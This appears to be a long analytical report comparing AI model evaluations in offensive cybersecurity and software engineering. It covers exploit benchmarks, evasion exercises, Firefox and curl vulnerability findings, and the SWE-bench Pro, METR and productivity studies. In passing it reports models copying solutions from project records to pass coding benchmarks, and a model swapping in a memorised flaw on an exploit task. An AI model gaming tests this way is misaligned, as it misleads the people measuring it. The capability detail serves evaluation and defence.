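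One explanation is that the scenarios demand abilities the exercises leave out. Irregular says models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix their own errors. Another explanation is that Astra's true success rate on the exercises is below 100%. A rate of 94% would be enough to explain 59% on an eight-step chain, and would still give an agent a 23% chance of succeeding 24 times in a row.

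Astra solved more of the long scenarios than Sol and did so more reliably. If it solved the same six scenarios as Sol plus three more, and succeeded equally often on all nine, the three additional scenarios would account for about 20 points of its 32-point gain, and greater reliability on the other six for about 12.

OpenAI models had already solved eight of Astra's nine scenarios, including at least two that Sol failed in this comparison. Sol itself may have solved those in the earlier assessment. Its failures on them are weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

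### Real products and doubtful difficulty labels

Irregular divides its real-product challenges into four bands of predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones. Astra did much better on easy challenges than on the rest, but did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

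Irregular predicts a challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it. It considers, among other things, how readable the code is, how closely people have already examined it, what access the agent starts with, how many steps an attack is likely to need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, it starts from the most similar software and adjusts the estimate. After the runs, it checks its predictions against the models' results.

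Chance could hide some of the expected drop in success on harder challenges. Irregular has not published how many challenges are in the three lower bands, but the percentages would fit, for example, 43 easy, 107 medium and 69 hard challenges, of which Sol would have solved 6, 16 and 12. With numbers this small, Sol's true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher on easy challenges than on hard ones and still produce these results.

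Some challenges may also have no solution, because nobody planted one. Unsolvable challenges cannot explain most of Sol's failures in the easy band, since Astra solved 63% of the challenges there. At minimum, nearly half of the challenges in the band were solvable but Sol did not solve them.

Another possibility is that one discovery solved several challenges. The suite combines products with different objectives, so a flaw that gives control of a database server might solve both an easy and a hard challenge on that server. If Sol's 34 successes came from a handful of such flaws, its success rate could be similar in every band. Astra's 52 additional successes could also have come from far fewer than 52 discoveries.

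The labels may measure something other than difficulty for a language model. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a framework for scoring security challenges, in which the score is meant to depend only on the challenge and not on whether a person or an AI attempts it. The results on real products suggest that this may not be possible, because the labels separated easy challenges from the rest for Astra but had no relation to difficulty for Sol.

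Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction can be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite. Averaging over many challenges removes random errors, but Sol's nearly equal success rates on easy and hard challenges are already averages. The totals, 34 against 86, are therefore more trustworthy than any claim about which level of difficulty Astra has reached. For example, it would be wrong to say that Astra has moved on from easy challenges to hard ones, because Sol already solved both about equally often.

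The number of runs per challenge is also unpublished, and it affects the size of the gap. Suppose Sol succeeds at a challenge in 10% of runs and Astra in 40%. With one run each, Astra is four times as likely to solve it. With five runs each, the chances of at least one success are 41% and 92%, so Astra is a little over twice as likely to solve it. Irregular concludes that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws "consistently", but the number of challenges solved does not show how often Astra would solve the same one again.

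### Hardened targets in two sets of hands

Neither model solved any of the seven elite challenges. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core of the system. The experts could not suggest ideas or direct the research.

Astra exploited the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

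Both findings can be right. OpenAI's agents had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular's had no access to the public internet. The targets may also have differed. Seven failures in seven challenges are compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%. Astra's successes show that the model can do this work, but OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they took, so we can't tell how reliably it does so.

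OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites these tests among the reasons for rating Astra's cyber capability as Critical. On its own, Irregular's result for hardened targets would have given less support for that rating.

### A perfect score and a rebuilt test

ExploitBench gives an agent 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into an exploit.

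Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for Sol in OpenAI's tests, but an agent can score 100% without succeeding on every attempt. The benchmark divides progress on each flaw into 16 stages, combines the stages reached in five attempts, and gives full marks if any attempt ends with the agent running code of its choice. An agent that failed 40% of its attempts on every flaw would still have about a 66% chance of scoring 100%.

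OpenAI also suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw from the following year. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This is the browser test on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits.

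The scoring changed along with the flaws, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much of the original score came from memory. The new version measures how often the agent runs its own code and gives no credit for partial progress. Neither 39.0% nor 5.5% corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 20, so both must be averages over repeated attempts, not the best of five. An agent that reached 12 of the 16 stages on every flaw would score 75% on the original test and zero on the new one, even if memory had no effect on either score. OpenAI also says the required result may be impossible with some of the 20 flaws. Rescoring the original 41 flaws by the new rule would separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the newer flaws.

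The next table compares Sol and Astra on several tests. Percentage points are a poor guide to improvement near the maximum score, so the last column shows how much the odds of success (successes per failure) grew. The odds are undefined for a score of 100%.

| Test | What the agent must do | Sol | Astra | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, evasion | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% | None |
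| SEC-bench Pro | Find known flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 times |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
| Irregular, real products | Reach an objective by any route | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times |
| Irregular, long scenarios | Carry out a whole attack | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program behaves without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
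| New ExploitBench | Exploit a recent flaw | 5.5% or 11.5% | 39.0% | 11 or 4.9 times |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like OpenAI's internal tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 17.5 times |

ExploitGym is the largest of OpenAI's tests, with 869 challenges, and is stricter than the original ExploitBench. It gives no credit for partial progress. A second AI agent also checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, so Astra could not have passed by exploiting a different one it remembered.

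Astra's gain over Sol was smaller on SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, two public collections of known flaws, than on Sandbox Bench and SRE-Bench, whose answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Nearly all the flaws in Sandbox Bench were unknown to the software's maintainers, and SRE-Bench uses privately written programs. If both models learned some of the known flaws in training, both could solve those tasks from memory, which would inflate both scores and hide part of Astra's lead. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tests also require different skills.

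### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The difference between tests is even wider for Anthropic's models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.1% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Most readers would call that a solid quantitative improvement.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, gives a second comparison. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla then fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got most of the way to a working exploit in 29 more attempts.

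If each model had 400 attempts, for example, the success rates would be 0.5% and 45%. Opus 4.6 had already succeeded twice, so this was not the first success, but a user who needed a working exploit would have gone from almost certain failure to a reasonable chance on each attempt.

The two tests may stop at different points in an attack. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* ranks security outcomes from triggering a flaw, to using it to run unauthorised code, to achieving an attacker's goal such as stealing data. CyberGym mainly tests whether an agent can trigger a known flaw, while the Firefox test also requires it to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so a test that stopped before exploitation would have missed its main weakness.

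Compounding alone probably doesn't explain the difference. An agent that succeeded at each step as often as Opus 4.6 does on CyberGym would finish about 0.5% of 13-step tasks. At Mythos Preview's success rate, it would finish about 9%, well short of 45%. If the number of attempts was anywhere near 400, Mythos Preview had probably improved much more at the later stages of writing an exploit than at triggering the flaw.

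The Firefox result also does not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic had cautioned that Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised page can do. The repeat test with Mythos Preview likewise targeted only the JavaScript engine. The 181 successes do not represent 181 different flaws, since Anthropic had reported only 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6.

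In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash in each run, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, one in tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

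Mythos Preview produced a little more than twice as many results as Opus 4.6 at the bottom of the scale, and it succeeded ten times at the top, where Opus 4.6 never had. Ten successes against none would be very unlikely if the models were equally good (p ≈ 0.002). But ten successes in 7,000 runs is only one per 700. That rate is useful to someone who can afford thousands of runs and recognise the successes automatically, but nearly useless to someone who needs a particular program tested quickly.

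These are the developer's own figures, and they cannot replace attempts by outsiders to reproduce the model's findings. Carlini and colleagues say they turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the company's usual benchmarks.

### When a short test is enough

Results on short and long tests sometimes match. Irregular found GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.4 on both the short Atomic Challenges and the long scenarios. Sol differed little from GPT-5.5 on either kind of test. Its scores on the short exercises were within two points of GPT-5.5's, it solved one long scenario that GPT-5.5 had not, and each success cost about the same or slightly more.

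The short exercises alone could not have settled the second comparison, because GPT-5.5 already had a perfect average in network attacks. An equal score from Sol could have meant that it was no better or that the exercises were too easy to show an improvement. The results on the long scenarios and real products made it more likely that Sol was no better. Irregular also noted that GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious flaws that Sol found.

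Short exercises are more informative when models still fail many of them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported steady progress on easy and medium exercises over 18 months, with the most notable change on hard ones. Its averages mixed different models and harnesses, so they are better evidence of a general trend than of the improvement from any one release.

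A short test can also overstate an improvement if it isolates a skill that improved more than the rest of the job. The odds of success grew faster on SRE-Bench, which tests only the ability to work out how a program behaves, than on Irregular's long scenarios. A firm that relied on SRE-Bench would probably expect too much from Astra on complete attacks.

Evasion could matter even more. Astra never failed a network or vulnerability exercise, so the two Atomic Challenges it never solved must both have been evasion exercises. Sol had solved all 22 challenges at least once in its earlier assessment. If a job required one success each in network, vulnerability and evasion tasks, and the chances were independent, Sol would finish 41% of jobs and Astra 52%. If nobody were watching the network and the agent could skip evasion, the figures would be 80% and 100%. Astra's advantage may therefore be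 much larger in complete attacks on undefended networks than against a client with working detection tools.

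## What maintainers and vulnerability researchers found in 2026

In April 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, git, Python, Django and more than twenty other open-source projects told Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, that they were getting more security reports and that the reports had become much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) calls his poll unscientific because he simply asked on the social network Mastodon. He has published counts for curl but gives no figures for the other projects.

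### From junk to too many good reports

During 2025, people sent curl so many worthless AI-written reports that the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. In March it began taking reports through HackerOne again, and the worthless ones had almost disappeared. Reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

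A report in 2026 was about as likely to be valid as one from 2024, but there were four or five times as many reports. If the share of valid reports stayed the same, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose by the same factor.

The end of the bounty may explain part of the improvement, since it removed the financial incentive to submit junk reports. But other projects noticed the same change, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar turnaround within a few months. The change at curl began in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so publicly available models probably caused most of it. Reporters rarely name the model they used, so nobody can credit curl's totals to a particular release.

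Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, warned sceptics in February not to bet against language models. In comments republished by Willison (2026), he defended Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had uncovered 500 zero-days. He thought finding vulnerabilities might suit language models better than any other software engineering problem, because flaws follow familiar patterns, there is a huge public record of past ones, and a model can use tools to check whether its idea works.

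In April, Stenberg predicted that curl would publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the project had confirmed 81, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts.

### 271 flaws in Firefox

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Of the 152 beyond those 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself. Mythos Preview found about a third of those 111, which were fixed in other releases. Other models found another third, and older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input until it crashes, found the rest.

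In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls 271 an extraordinary number. He also quotes the first announcement, in which Mozilla reported that an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the models alone, because Mozilla had changed much more than the model. The first flaws came from Anthropic in February. Mozilla then built its own harness, tried it with Opus 4.6, and spread the work over many machines, each searching one file. It switched to Mythos Preview only after making these changes.

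Mozilla credits both better models and its better ways of using them. Its monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before Firefox 150 came out. It also says newer models made the whole process more effective because they were better at finding flaws, writing test cases that demonstrate them and explaining their effects. But its account doesn't include how many flaws Opus 4.6 found with the same harness, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from the model. Opus 4.6 had also searched first, which probably led to the removal of some of the easier flaws before Mythos Preview started.

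Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, so its count of 271 flaws is not a count of working attacks. It rates memory errors that produce recognisable crashes as high-severity, and assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly attempted one kind of attack that an earlier redesign of the browser had made impossible.

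A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the Firefox 150 release notes credited Claude with only three flaws. Mozilla explains that it groups the flaws it finds internally into a few large entries, and that the three separate credits are for earlier reports from Anthropic's staff.

### One vulnerability in curl

Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never received access, so someone who had it scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

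According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools he had used before. He added that curl was only one codebase and the model might do much better on others.

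### Why did the two results differ?

Many vulnerabilities remained in curl, which counts against the most common explanation, that other tools had already cleaned it up. In late May, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, which would bring the year's total to thirty. The project then confirmed about fifty more, bringing the total to 81 by November. The security company AISLE alone has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over roughly a year. Stenberg does note, however, that the first tools had the easiest bugs to find.

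In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code, reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg rates its severity as high. As of his May summary, curl had last used that rating in October 2023. Some of the later discoveries may involve code written after the Mythos scan, but it is unlikely that all of them do, so the scan probably missed many flaws.

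Firefox is also far larger than curl, which could account for much of the difference in vulnerabilities found, but a single finding in curl is too little to show how much. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl's 178,000 lines, and at that rate it would need about 48 million lines to find 271. But even if scans of 178,000 lines found 5.5 vulnerabilities on average, about one scan in forty would find one or none. At that average, about nine million lines would be enough to find 271.

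The type of flaw probably matters too. Mozilla's harness writes and runs a test case, and a memory error often crashes the program in a way that software can recognise, which provides the quick feedback Ptacek had in mind. In curl, a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Many of the others require someone to judge what the program ought to do, and Mythos Preview's three false alarms were errors in that judgement.

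The two projects also used the model differently. Mozilla's engineers spent months improving their harness, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. curl got one report from one initial scan, and the scanner reread the code to check each finding. A second scan of the May version of curl, using a harness like Mozilla's, would show whether the first scan missed the other flaws because of the model or the method.

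Differences in how the projects rate flaws explain less. Even if Mozilla had left out everything it rated low, 260 flaws would remain. But these differences do affect how reliable a scanner appears. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five (11%), all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. The change recommended in one of the rejected reports would have created the vulnerability described there.

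Therefore, 11% of the scanner's reports correctly identified a vulnerability, and 91% correctly identified some kind of problem. Stenberg had recently raised the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring's 15% to 16%. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the scanner uses, so these results cannot show how much Claude Fable 5.1 or any other release contributed.

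### What AISLE gave its cheaper models

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort tested small and cheap models on two flaws from the announcement. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. The first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was 17 years old and let an attacker take over a machine from the network. The second was a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another came close.

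Each model received the faulty function by itself, often with a hint. The FreeBSD hint was that the code handled network data and that the sender controlled one of the lengths. The OpenBSD hint was the kind of arithmetic involved. The models answered in a single call, without tools. In follow-up questions they also discussed how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none had to produce a working exploit. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

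After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort tested both versions repeatedly. The models found the flaw in every run on the faulty version but raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired one. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would also have found the flaw every time. Only GPT-OSS-120B got both versions right in every run.

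Critics objected that recognising a flaw in the right function is much easier than finding that function. Fort responded with a second test, described in *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner that gives a model every file of a codebase in turn, asks it to describe the file and look for flaws, and then has it recheck each finding several times. Because the scanner goes through every file this way, the model doesn't need to know where to look.

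With this scanner, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the 1,653-line file that contained it. In 18 runs on the repaired file, they wrongly reported the flaw once, not counting any other false alarms. Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and he examined the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. Model usage for all the experiments cost under $100. Fort acknowledges that this approach would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found.

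In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated part of the test, using Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that run on a home computer. Neither model reported the known flaw in its first run. In repeats of the step that had gone wrong, one model recognised the flaw in all 17 attempts and the other kept it in 11 of 14.

False alarms were a more persistent problem. One of the first runs produced 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect. At that rate, scanning the whole kernel would produce about 21,000 findings. Fort's own scan left only hundreds, so the rate depends on the model and the files. An extra check for whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five. In the researcher's tests, this check never discarded the known flaw.

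| Test | What the model received | Known FreeBSD flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with context | Found by 8 of 8 models | 13 of 19 runs on the repaired function |
| Fort, second test | The whole file, with automatic notes and rechecks | Found in 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file, counting only this flaw |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files, using Fort's scanner | Missed in both first runs, usually found in repeats | 29 of 30 findings in one run |

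Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tried a simpler request. In *Needles and haystacks*, Boberg gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, testing each model eight times. A penetration tester who reviewed the sceptics' arguments reports that no model found either flaw, and that most attempts still failed when the prompt named the function.

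Fort's smaller models did better on a file of the same kind because his software prompted them to look for specific kinds of mistakes and recheck their answers. This supports his view that the system around a model matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that his models could replace Mythos Preview in a simpler system. According to Fort, Mythos Preview also had help in Anthropic's method, since a model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. But Mythos Preview could then run the program to test its ideas, which Fort's models could not do.

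A fair replication would give Mythos Preview and the cheaper models the same unpatched codebase, budget and tools, with no hints. It would test many flaws, including subtle ones like OpenBSD's, and use models trained before those flaws became public. People would have to check every finding, or a random sample, to count false alarms. Semgrep's *Mythos* is right that finding a known flaw afterwards means little without that count. A separate test should cover exploits, where Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's largest improvement.

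### How far the sceptics' case goes

Public commentary often went further than Fort had. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He cited Fort's experiment and a similar statement by Hugging Face's chief executive as separate evidence. A reader replied that the chief executive was only quoting Fort's experiment, so Newport had counted it twice.

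Schneier made a narrower argument in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay of 17 April written with David Lie. He called Anthropic's examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had wrongly reported safe code as vulnerable. He also cited AISLE's results as a reason to doubt the size of the advance. Twelve days later he welcomed the Firefox result and agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get fixes to users quickly. The two positions are compatible because Mozilla's count came from the people who had to fix the code, and Anthropic's announcement had no such count.

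The penetration tester judged that Mythos Preview was probably much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but probably not much better than GPT-5.5 at security work in general. GPT-5.5 also cost less, so it might be the better choice for most jobs. The tester considered the curl result real but not decisive. That seems about right, although later discoveries in curl weaken one of the tester's reasons, which was that there was little left to find there.

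### Weighing practitioners' reports

Firefox and curl became the best-known cases because Firefox's result was so large and curl's so small, which makes them a poor guide to what a typical project would find. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 by 22 May and judged 90.8% valid. If they received the most convincing ones first, the rate among the other 21,119 could be much lower. Checking a random sample of a few hundred would give a fairly good answer to Schneier's question about false alarms.

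The number of fixes is an even less direct measure of a model, because it also depends on how many people are available to make them. Only 97 fixes from that project had reached the software by the same date, while Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month by assigning a large team. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on security reports.

Several of these sources have differing commercial interests. Anthropic gains if customers believe its newest model is essential, and AISLE gains if they believe the surrounding system matters more. Vidoc Security, another security company, ran a similar test with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and concluded in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described. clearbluejar's author teaches a paid course on this kind of software. Mozilla and Stenberg don't sell a model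 or a scanner, which makes their counts more valuable, though Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic and Stenberg with AISLE.

AISLE's record with real software is also weak evidence that cheap models are enough. Fort told Axios (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026) that the company combines proprietary models with open ones it has trained further. He later pointed out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. Comparing the companies' output reveals little about their models unless both spent similar effort.

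Very few reports compare an old and a new model on the same target. Fort gave many models the same code, but Mythos Preview was not among them. curl's scanners each examined a different version of the code. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* comes closer, pointing out that the older Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 already had the public description of the flaw, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited it by itself.

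Anthropic's repeated Firefox experiment gave both models the same flaws to exploit, but it was not independent because Anthropic developed the models. Mozilla is best placed to run an independent comparison. It could run its current harness with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, at equal budgets, on the January 2026 version of Firefox, which predates the first fixes for AI-found flaws. Mozilla could compare the models' findings with the hundreds of flaws it has since repaired, and its engineers would need to check only the findings that did not match.

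## Long tasks in software engineering and research

An agent that breaks into a simulated network can prove it by producing a captured file or password. Success is harder to verify in software engineering, where a change can pass every test and still be badly written, and harder still in research, where there is often no test. Newer models do better at both, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on who or what checks the result.

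### A coding benchmark with broken tasks

In SWE-bench Pro, an agent has to reimplement past changes to real software projects. Automatic tests check that the new feature works and that the rest of the program still works. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI recommended this benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others were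 lax enough that incomplete work could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names that the original developers had chosen.

Broken tasks could account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, and only if the early models failed all of them and the latest passed all of them. The other 27 points would have to come from sound tasks.

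The top score is harder to interpret because, if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes, but in other cases the model must have guessed or already known what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Copying could also have raised scores on sound tasks, so some of the 27 points may not reflect better programming.

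### Would maintainers accept the code?

Software projects usually receive changes as pull requests, which other developers review before merging them into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether code that passes a benchmark's tests would also pass this review. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. The models had worked without human help and could not revise their code in response to comments.

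Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

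METR found weak evidence that the gap between test pass rates and acceptance by maintainers was growing. The oldest Claude model in the study passed the tests on 30 of 95 tasks, and the newest passed on 63. Acceptance by maintainers also rose, but by 9.6 points a year less than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so the gap may not have changed.

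The reasons for rejection are more informative about individual releases. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly changed, but many pull requests that would have failed the tests now failed only because of poor code quality, and the number of tasks that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the test results barely reflected, with passes rising only from 60 to 63.

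Better instructions and a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A company's records can show whether developers deliver more when they use these models every day. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company mainly used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and set no spending limits.

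By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's chosen measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. Some of this growth was not due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. This estimate is uncertain because productive developers may use AI more for reasons unrelated to its benefits.

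Anthropic released three major models during the study, but He and colleagues could not tell how much any of them had increased output. They looked for a jump in output after each release and, as a check, after a made-up release in August 2025. The made-up release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, because AI use across the company was growing so fast that almost any date would have looked like a turning point. So a team whose output doubles while new models come out can't assume that the models caused it.

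*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools belonged to three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on assigned tasks by themselves. Commits, or recorded changes to code, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two, and 180% with all three. The table shows the combined effect of all three on later stages of the work.

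| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing a version that people can install, and they may shrink again after release. Across four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. They cannot tell from their data whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

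The researchers' explanation is that a release needs human work as well as code, and more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which code (*X*) and human work (*H*) have equal weight, the standard formula for output would be:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both quantities start at 1, so output does too. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. But if a new model also let people do their part twice as fast, output would rise to about 2.3. A release that takes over some of the reviewing could therefore matter much more than one that writes code faster, even if both score the same on a coding benchmark.

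### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents based on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

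Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, at least two others checked it for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

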